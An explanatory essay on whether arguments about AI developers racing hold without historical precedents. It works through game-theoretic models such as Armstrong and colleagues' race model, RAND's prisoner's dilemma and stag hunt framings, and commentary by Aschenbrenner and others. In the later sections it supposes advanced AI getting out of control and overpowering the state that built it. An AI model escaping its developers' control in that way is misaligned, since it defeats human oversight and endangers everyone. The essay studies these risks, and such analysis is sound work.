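# Incentive and race arguments about AI developers: do they hold without historical precedents?

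## What does the race argument claim, and what counts as a precedent?

The race argument is the claim that competition leads AI developers to take more risk than they would take alone or under a binding agreement. The developers are the companies and states that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from one between two superpowers, and finds that neither is regulated in any meaningful sense. Many people present the argument as plain logic, on the grounds that anyone with the developers' incentives would hurry. Critics reply that it rests on an unstated assumption about history, namely that AI developers will behave as rival navies, nuclear powers or competing industries once did. A precedent is a past case of such rivalry, from outside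 AI, that someone uses as evidence for how AI developers will behave.

One of the best-known public versions comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty between the United States and China fanciful. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of only months might be enough. Any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain from it. Each side would then have reason to start a secret crash programme and to suspect the other of doing the same. Arms control would be "extremely unstable", because "breakout" would be too easy. He therefore advises a coalition of democracies to build a lead of perhaps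 two years, spend part of it on safety, and offer its rivals a deal once they know they have lost.

Other people start from the same incentives and give the opposite advice. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute, and he also wants coordination. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, reached the opposite conclusion. Arbel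 and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote him as saying that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins".

### The five premises

Without the policy advice, the argument runs as follows.

1. Being first is worth much more than being second.
2. A developer can gain speed by giving up safety.
3. Part of the harm falls on others.
4. Developers act on their own payoffs.
5. No binding agreement stops them.

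So developers take more risk than they would jointly choose.

The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two couriers serve the same street, and each shop gives its parcel to whichever arrives first. If both keep to the speed limit, they share the work and each earns 50 a day. If only one speeds, the speeder takes most of the jobs and clears 70, while the other earns 20. If both speed, they again share the work evenly, but fines and repairs reduce each courier's earnings to 30.

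| | B keeps to the limit | B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| **A speeds** | A 70, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

Each number is a payoff, which is how much a player values an outcome. Speeding is a dominant choice, meaning that it gives a courier a higher payoff whatever the other does (70 against 50 if the other is careful, 30 against 20 if not). The outcome in which both speed is also the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both couriers would prefer the outcome in which both are careful and each gets 50, but neither can bring it about alone. The table leaves out the risk to pedestrians, which is an externality, a harm or risk that an action imposes on people other than the one who decides.

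This result depends on the order of the payoffs in the table. Suppose the police concentrate on lone speeders, so that speeding against a careful rival brings in 40 instead of 70. A courier who expects the other to be careful now does best to be careful too, so both keeping to the limit becomes a second equilibrium. Game theorists call the original pattern a prisoner's dilemma and the new one a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of racing that uses tables of this kind, advises readers to put little weight on the specific numbers beyond their order.

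Premise 3 says that part of the harm falls on others, and the couriers help show that "others" could mean competitors or the public. If the two couriers merged into one firm, nobody would speed to beat a rival, and the losses they inflict on each other would stop. The merged firm might still drive faster than the pedestrians would like. Only harm to fellow competitors can explain why developers who race take more risk than the same developers would jointly choose. Harm to the public is a reason to distrust even the joint choice, and it applies to a monopolist too. The economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger added by a lab's speed that the lab does not itself bear. The model's benchmark is the research effort that would be best for all the labs together, and Gan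 notes that this leaves out consumers and any losses outside the labs.

Premise 4 is that developers act on their own payoffs. If a payoff may include anything a developer cares about, the premise is close to true by definition and predicts very little. It makes substantive predictions only if someone specifies what the payoff includes, such as revenue, national power or the developer's own survival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Someone who believes him can keep the premise by including the mission in Anthropic's payoff, but can then no longer predict the company's behaviour from its profits.

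Premise 5, that no binding agreement stops the developers, has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that no such agreement exists today, which anyone can check. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but as Gan points out, it has no penalties and no limit on speed. Aschenbrenner needs the strong reading, that no agreement could hold. That is a forecast, and people who make forecasts about treaties tend to rely on past treaties.

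Even if we grant all five premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because "much more" and "part of" don't specify amounts. A developer that expects to die in a catastrophe it causes has some reason to be careful, but whether that reason outweighs the prize depends on the size of each. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find both outcomes in a single model. When the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Two chief executives expressed a preference similar to the second case at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very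 hard to get.

### Five kinds of support

A premise can have five kinds of support, and many premises have more than one.

Mathematical proof is the most secure kind of evidence, but it covers the least. For example, Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms that see each other's decisions perfectly and immediately will never develop the technology past the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen for good. At that point, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see it stop, find nothing to gain by going on alone, and stop as well. Stopping is therefore safe, so neither firm goes further. Like any proof, this one depends on its assumptions, and it does not show whether OpenAI can in fact see what Google is doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, similarly cautions that race models apply to real development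 only under the conditions they represent, and that liability or the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

The "if" part is often stipulated, meaning that the modeller assumes a premise without deriving it or giving evidence for it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of a race for AI supremacy, a developer that follows safety procedures gives up some payoff and moves at speed 1, while a developer that ignores them gives up nothing and moves faster. Premise 2, that giving up safety increases speed, is true in that model because its builders assumed it. This is legitimate, since every model needs assumptions, but stipulated numbers are easy to mistake for estimates. In Gan's baseline, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. Both figures are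 judgments that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says plainly that they describe a scenario.

A premise has support by derivation if it follows from other stated premises or from known facts about AI itself. Gan begins with such a fact: serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all draw on the same chips, so computing power spent on one is not available for the others. No arms race comes into it. The fact yields somewhat less than premise 2, though. A lab can find chips for faster research by serving fewer customers while it leaves safety research alone, and that is how the labs in Gan's racing model behave. (Speed can still add danger there by another route, because safety knowledge takes time to build up and a faster lab has had fewer months to build it.)

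Measurement means looking at what AI developers do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson treat this as their most significant example of how quickly AI knowledge leaks, and they conclude that being ahead brings only small and temporary rewards. The four months are only indirect evidence about premise 1, that being first is worth much more than being second, because they measure how long a lead lasted rather than what it was worth. Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a few months could be decisive, could accept the measurement and keep his conclusion.

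The last kind of argument, which both sides of the dispute use, is induction from precedents, or projecting a pattern from past cases onto AI. For example, an article on international AI agreements in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, claims that the dynamic that drove the pursuit of technological superiority in the Cold War now drives much of the effort to develop advanced AI. Such an inference is as strong as the similarity between the old case and the new one. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, doubts the similarity. He argues that anyone could count battleships and missiles, whereas AI is software that dozens of private firms build for profit, and he thinks last century's precedents are an unpromising guide. Yet he closes with a precedent of his own, the internet, which changed the world without any talk of an internet arms race. Arbel and Tokson also use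 precedents. They argue that even before the digital era new weapons spread quickly from one country to others able to build them, but they concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades.

### Where an idea comes from and what supports it

A past case can also play a part in an argument without being evidence. An engineer may copy the shape of a wing from a bird, but the evidence that the aircraft will fly comes from testing the wing in a wind tunnel. Similarly, the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), takes the term "arms race" from military history, but the incentive it describes to skimp on safety comes from its assumption that the first AI will be very powerful.

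Much of the later work borrows from the economics of patent races. In those models, which date from around 1980, several firms invest in research and the first to succeed gets the reward, so each firm's effort lowers the others' chances. Fudenberg and Koh say that they keep the "competitive force" of such races, in that a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. They add a disaster that would end every firm's profits at once. Gan builds on the same literature. None of this requires data on how drug companies or electronics makers behaved, because a theorem about two players whose profits follow a certain pattern holds for any two players whose profits follow it, including AI developers.

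A modeller would go a step further by borrowing evidence from patent races, for instance by assuming that the first AI developer will keep its market because patent holders kept theirs. It would be a mistake to carry that assumption over unexamined, because the winner of a patent race takes the prize through a monopoly that the law grants the inventor for a term of years. Nobody grants the first developer to reach an AI capability a monopoly on it, so anyone who assumes a winner-take-all prize in an AI race needs other grounds for it.

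A model's origin is still worth knowing, mainly because it hints at what its builders may have left out. In the earliest patent-race models, each firm decided only once how much to invest, so it could not watch a rival and ease off. The models also left out the risk of destroying all the contestants, since patent races do not usually carry it. Anyone applying these models to AI has to ask whether those omissions matter there. Fudenberg and Koh add both the ability to respond to rivals and the risk of shared destruction.

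We can therefore test the argument by removing every past case and asking what still supports each premise. Aschenbrenner's chapter argues that being first is valuable because automated researchers would compress decades of military progress into a few years. This is a forecast about AI, so removing past cases doesn't affect it. But the chapter would need other support for the step from a technological lead to victory in war, because it bases that step on the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead lost 292 people while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

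Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty depends less on precedent. He mentions the record of climate agreements and, in a footnote, the naval limits that followed the First World War, but his core reasoning needs neither. If a lead of a few months decides everything, and if a country can start a crash programme in secret, then countries gain by cheating. That follows from the incentives alone, although both conditions still need support. Removing the precedents would weaken the chapter's advice most. He defends his plan, to get ahead first and then offer rivals a deal, by saying that the United States did the same with nuclear weapons, and he calls it the only path "that's been shown to work".

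## What does the first formal AI race model assume and prove?

Armstrong and colleagues published *Racing to the precipice* as a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. Later modellers still start from it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit it with the first formal account of a race to the bottom over superintelligence. At eight pages, it is short enough to examine in full.

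The model has n teams, each trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capability is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

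Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, the most capable team possible scores 0 with every precaution, the same as the least capable team possible with none. If µ is 10, precautions rarely change who wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that at e = 0.4 a firm regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Despite the name, two firms on friendly terms would have a high e if losing the race meant losing everything.

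A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, as would teams that could sign a binding agreement, because the only drawback of caution in the model is falling behind in the race. All the risk in the model therefore comes from competition, which makes it an unusually pure version of the race argument. The model also excludes a monopolist who is careless, or who takes every precaution and still fails.

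### When no team knows its own strength

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since every team faces the same problem, we can look for a Nash equilibrium in which all teams choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n.

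Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon).

1. Its score rises by ε. That changes the result only if the leading rival was ahead by less than ε, which has probability ε/µ, because capabilities lie evenly across a range of length µ. (With more rivals there are more teams that might be just ahead, but a smaller chance that the one just ahead is also in the lead. For an even spread the two effects cancel.)
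2. Overtaking that rival is worth es. The team can expect s if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival with the same precautions wins, and the difference is es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/µ.
3. With probability 1/n the team was going to win anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives **s = µ/(en)**.

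If µ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more. Even a fully safe team then gains nothing by reducing safety, so every team chooses s = 1 and the risk is zero.

If two teams have e = 1, each considers losing as bad as a disaster. At µ = 1 they choose s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both were fully safe. The risk falls to zero at µ = 2. It also falls to zero if µ stays at 1 and e drops to 0.5, because en is then 1, which equals µ.

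Bova and colleagues studied the "windfall clause" as a way to lower e. Under such a clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make from AI. By their formula, if the winner must donate half and every firm values the donations as highly as its own profits, e falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk in the example disappears. If the firms give a donated dollar only half the value of a dollar they keep, e falls to two thirds and a 25 percent risk remains.

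### When teams know more

In the second version, each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. Extra risk harms a team only if it wins, and a weak team knows it probably won't, so weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and e = 1, the equilibrium is s = x/2. (In general it is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.) Each team's score is then also x/2, so the stronger team still wins. At µ = 1, the stronger of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 67 percent.

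Strong teams don't make up for the low safety of weak ones, because even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.5, which is what every team would choose with no information. Stronger teams give up part of their advantage to be safer, which halves the range of scores. A team that makes the same small cut in safety is therefore twice as likely to overtake a rival.

In the third version, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the gap between the top two, Δ (delta), matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from doing so. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to lower its safety and overtake. A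 leader that is ahead by e or more can be fully safe. At µ = 1 and e = 1, the average gap between two teams is 1/3, and the risk is again 67 percent.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, worked out from the formulas in the paper.

| | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Own capability known** | 67% | 33% | 56% |
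| **All capabilities known** | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues are best known for finding that information makes the race more dangerous. They overstate this in their abstract, where they claim that the danger increases the more teams know about each other and themselves. Ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge. But in the last column, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, and they acknowledge in the body of the paper that this can happen when µ and e are both low. In the same column, halving e makes the race completely safe only if nobody knows anything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) narrowed the finding further in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where they found public knowledge less risky than private knowledge except where small leads in performance are very likely to decide the race.

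More teams usually mean more danger. With five teams instead of two, at e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 80 percent without information and from 67 to 83 percent in the other two versions. But the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, it is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak. In a newer model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a more fragmented industry is also more dangerous, because fragmentation affects how firms divide their resources between speed and safety.

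### The stipulated assumptions

These results all follow from a set-up that is mostly stipulated. Armstrong and colleagues say openly that they "simply assume that there is a definite probability" of a disaster caused by AI, which rises as a team takes fewer precautions. The minus sign in c − s adds a separate assumption, that skimping on safety makes a team more likely to win. This assumption matters at least as much, because if safety work did not slow a team down, the minus sign would go, and with it all the risk in the model. Whether safety work does slow AI teams down is an empirical question, and the paper offers no evidence on it.

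Relaxing the model's other assumptions moves the result in different directions. The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption because research involves luck, so they let the weaker side win sometimes. When two states know nothing about their capabilities, the new formula for safety is the old one with an extra factor in the denominator. The factor equals 1 when the highest score is certain to win, and it shrinks as luck matters more. If it fell to one half, the 50 percent risk in the example above would vanish.

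The model also assumes that the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser's precautions have more effect on the risk, because each state bears the burden of its own caution while all of them share the benefit. The model further assumes that the race ends once someone wins. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption in their model and list it as a limitation, since a beaten country might go on to build its own system.

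In the model, each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts, but the model doesn't include that process. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that a laboratory's investment in safety may change radically over time, and may rise a great deal once its leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. The commenter concluded that the danger of knowing one's own progress was less certain than it appears in the paper. The objection is fair, because a team in the model that learns it is strong learns about its odds of winning but not about how dangerous its AI is.

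Finally, e cannot exceed 1, so the model excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success, though the paper mentions them. Roussel and colleagues say that their model, unlike the earlier one, allows the cost of losing control of AI to exceed the benefit of winning. The two models differ less than this suggests. Let W be what a state loses when its rival wins safely, and C the cost of a catastrophe, both measured against a safe win worth 1. If we shift and rescale the payoffs so that catastrophe is 0 and winning is 1, they match those in the earlier model with e = W/(1 + C). Suppose a rival's victory would cost a state everything it hoped to gain, so that W is 1, and a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning is good. Then e is 1/11, which the 2013 model already allows, and two ignorant teams in that model would be fully safe whenever µ was at least 2/11.

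This conversion also connects the fear of extinction with the fear of a rival's supremacy, though people with these different fears often seem to talk past each other. The worse a catastrophe looks to the developers themselves, the lower e is and the more careful they are, while fear of a rival's victory has the opposite effect. Racing is very dangerous only if developers regard losing as nearly as bad as disaster, if skimping on safety makes them much faster, or if there are many of them.

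### From the theorem to real developers

For teams that know nothing, the theorem shows that racing is dangerous if µ is less than en. This small model usefully replaces a general worry about competition with a test of three quantities. It also shows that competition alone is not enough to make a race dangerous, since two bitter rivals can be perfectly safe at µ = 2.

But the theorem doesn't give values for its three quantities. Anyone can count the leading developers, but e is harder to estimate because it depends on how a company or government values outcomes that have never happened. There is almost no basis for estimating µ, which compares the range of ability among AI developers with the handicap that full safety would impose, and nobody knows what full safety would consist of. In the example, doubling µ lowers the risk from 50 percent to zero. Anyone who quotes either figure as a forecast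 has chosen a value of µ without saying so.

Later papers do not always distinguish the model's assumption from its conclusion. Gan correctly cites the model for showing how, given its set-up, the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. But *Against racing to AGI* relies on the premise that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage, and lists the 2016 article among works that have "argued for this assumption". Armstrong and colleagues assumed that premise, by putting a minus sign before safety in their model, and gave no evidence for it.

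### Is the model independent of precedent?

Neither the proof nor the paper's list of seven references mentions a past race. Most of the references are about how powerful or dangerous advanced AI might be and how to control it, and one is about information that does harm when people know it. The phrase "arms race" also fits the mathematics poorly. Another commenter in *AI arms race* observed that in an arms race each side wants to stay ahead in case of a fight, whereas the teams in the paper want to reach a destination first. The commenter called that "just a plain old race" and put the race for the first nuclear bomb in the same category.

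The model therefore doesn't assume that AI developers will behave like past arms racers. But anyone who uses it to predict what OpenAI or China will do needs a reason to think that c − s describes them, and the paper doesn't explain where that reason should come from.

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise the earlier model and add the historical cases it lacks. They present their model's basic elements as grounded in existing technology races. They cite an anthrax outbreak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed over 100 people, to show that developing a weapon can endanger people far beyond the developers. They use the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, to illustrate the tension between safety and speed. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged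 the government to delay for more calculations and tests. These cases give readers a reason to believe that some real races have had the features the equations describe, but they don't make the equations more valid, and whether AI development shares those features is a separate question.

*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) gives a general account of this last step. It suggests that economists often treat a model as a "theoretical case" and compare it with a real problem, much as they would a historical episode or a laboratory experiment. How similar the case is to the problem is a judgment made outside the formal model. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of the AI race paper also considered how well its model fits AI. One pointed out that nothing in the paper is specific to AI, and that the model would fit bioengineering or a superweapon just as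 well. Another conceded that it could fit many problems, but suspected that it would fit AI more naturally than most.

On this view a theorem has no special authority over a precedent, since applying either to AI requires a judgment of similarity. Both do seem to require that judgment, but the theorem has an advantage that this view understates. A precedent has thousands of features, and nobody can be sure which of them produced the outcome. The model has only a few features, all stated explicitly, so we can check each one against AI, and much of that checking can use facts about AI development instead of facts about the 1940s. So even applying the model doesn't require precedents, provided that evidence about AI can serve the purpose for which Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sverdlovsk and the Manhattan Project.

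Historical cases can also show what a model leaves out. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, one reason the United States put development ahead of safety was that it did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. In the 2013 model, ignorance is the safest condition, but even the ignorant teams know the true range of capabilities and the odds of every value in it. The Americans thought Germany was much further ahead than it was. The model doesn't include that kind of error, which a developer in 2026 could also make.

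## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose from a continuous range of safety levels. Public arguments about the AI race usually rely on a simpler game, where two sides each choose to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets the reward, R. If both race, each gets the punishment, P. If only one races, it gets the temptation, T, and the side that held back gets the sucker's payoff, S.

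The couriers' original table was a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order T > R > P > S. Once the police concentrated on lone speeders, the table became a stag hunt, with R the highest payoff and S the lowest. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about two hunters who need each other to bring down a stag, though either could leave and hunt hare alone.

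The two games differ in whether T is greater than R, meaning that a side that is sure of the other's restraint would still rather race. This is true in a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back is worth little unless cheating is penalized. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to keep the agreement as long as it believes the other will, so the agreement needs no penalties, only a way for each side to know what the other is doing. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same distinction between verification, which provides information about a rival, and enforcement, which changes the rival's payoffs. A treaty with inspectors but no sanctions could hold in a stag hunt, but would fail in a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides play only once.

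### RAND's two-country model

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation that worked on military strategy. In 2025 RAND published *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which adapts the dilemma to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

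Two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development, without seeing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will reach AGI. (Whether an AI race has a single winner is a separate question.) The country that reaches AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of reaching AGI. If only one accelerates, the other reaches it with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both get c less, where c stands for catastrophic risks such as losing control of the AI.

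Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter. Two baseline countries can each expect 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize to 80, so the better odds are worth 20. In general, they are worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). Which game this is depends on whether c is smaller or larger than that amount.

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both baseline (R)** | 60 | 60 |
| **Accelerating alone (T)** | 70 | 50 |
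| **Both accelerate (P)** | 50 | 30 |
| **Baseline alone (S)** | 30 | 10 |

The left column is a prisoner's dilemma and the right column is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Since x cannot fall below zero, the better odds are never worth more than half the gap between A and B. If c is more than half that gap, the game is a stag hunt, no matter how much faster acceleration is.

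In both columns a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to. This follows from the assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once the rival has accelerated, joining in adds no danger. If each country's acceleration instead added its own c, joining in would add as much danger as going first, and the game could not be a stag hunt. It would be a prisoner's dilemma when c was low, and when c was high each country would do best to stay at baseline whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that could change the game.

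In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive, in which case the countries collect a smaller, interim return from the AI they have so far. If both countries hold back until one cheats, and both accelerate for good after that, restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma. It lasts if p is high enough and mutual restraint brings better interim returns than mutual acceleration.

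If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, their formula implies that a country that cheats is certain to incur the cost c, because both countries will accelerate from then on. It gets better odds only if AGI arrives in the round in which it cheats. In the left column, where c is 10 and the better odds are worth 20, cheating therefore isn't worthwhile as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below one half. A round is in effect the time it takes to catch a cheat, so faster detection lowers that chance and can partly replace formal penalties.

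Abraham and colleagues call the model "mathematically neutral", and the algebra is, since it allows either game and contains no past case. But their review of earlier work opens with studies of Cold War rivalry and of the security dilemma, in which one state's defences look like a threat to another. Their title also names only one of the two games, and they estimate none of the four quantities needed to determine which one applies. In the text, they state each result as a conditional, so a reader who concludes that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma has drawn that from the title or the history, not from the equations.

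A second RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), relies on the precedent more openly. It starts from the comparison with nuclear weapons and from a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, but conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds the risk of a catastrophe that builds up over time.

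### Where the game changes

That risk is the main subject of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued that AGI is nothing like nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, which makes deterrence possible. Ash argued that building AGI is the same action as firing it, so a country that refrains from building it has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

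In the post's model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one builds, it wins, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise, the winner gains W and the loser loses W.

1. Suppose the rival pauses. Pausing too gives 0, while building gives (1 − q)W − qD.
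2. Building is therefore better only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which rearranges to **q < W/(W + D)**.
3. Suppose instead that the rival builds. Pausing gives −(1 − q)W − qD. Building gives −qD, because the even chances of winning and losing cancel out. Building is better unless doom is certain.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold in step 2 and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50 percent is right only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

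The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula, because a country whose rival has paused cannot lose. The post is therefore right that fear of a rival's victory, which dominates the public debate, can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

But that fear does affect how much trust a stag hunt requires. With the same payoffs, pausing is a country's best choice only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause exceeds (1 − q)W/(qD). The table gives this threshold for D = 9W.

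| Probability of doom (q) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | no confidence is enough |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

These figures assume that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, the confidence needed at q = 20 percent rises from 44 to 71 percent. When q is just above the line, the confidence needed is close to certainty. So Ash's worry is still a reason to race for anyone who distrusts the other side.

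Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about trust. They also describe the race between states as a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma), and they argue that verification could be "far from perfect" because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint while the rival races 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will cooperate is above one in nine. These payoffs are stipulated, and some others would require a much higher chance. Katzke and Futerman also show how distrust can lead a state to race. In their example, a United States that puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent should still build advanced AI if it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will otherwise do so and considers that outcome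 equally bad.

The better part of their case does not depend on the table. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would overpower even a nuclear-armed state. But an AI able to do that could also overpower the state that built it if it got out of control. Katzke and Futerman add that only a very rapid jump in capability would give one country such a lead, and that a rapid jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI. Thus the assumption that makes W large tends to make D and q large too. This is a derivation from premises about AI, with no arms race in it. (They do use precedents later, when they argue from studies of arms control that a ban on superintelligence would be unusually easy to verify.)

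*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by adjusting payoffs one at a time. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. It first lowers P to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. It then lowers T to 3, because even a country that gets to AGI first may fail to dominate the others, and says that racing is no longer dominant. But by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definitions, this is still a weak prisoner's dilemma, because racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. For the argument to work, T would have to fall below 3, which sanctions or deterrence might achieve.

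The August post has its own gap, in that q is the same whether one side builds or both do. According to the race argument, competition makes developers take more risk, so q should be higher when both build. Suppose that D is 9W, and that the chance of losing control is 15 percent in a race but 8 percent for a country that builds alone and can take its time. A country deciding whether to break an agreement would be building alone, at least at first, so the relevant chance is 8 percent. That makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, even though 15 percent would put it safely above the line.

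### Can rushing be the losing move?

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, made the general argument in TIME in 2023, years before the formula. Grace wrote that in an ordinary arms race, one side could in theory get ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", and in that case rushing can be the losing move even for someone who cares only about their own side. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that someone else might sprint anyway, less carefully.

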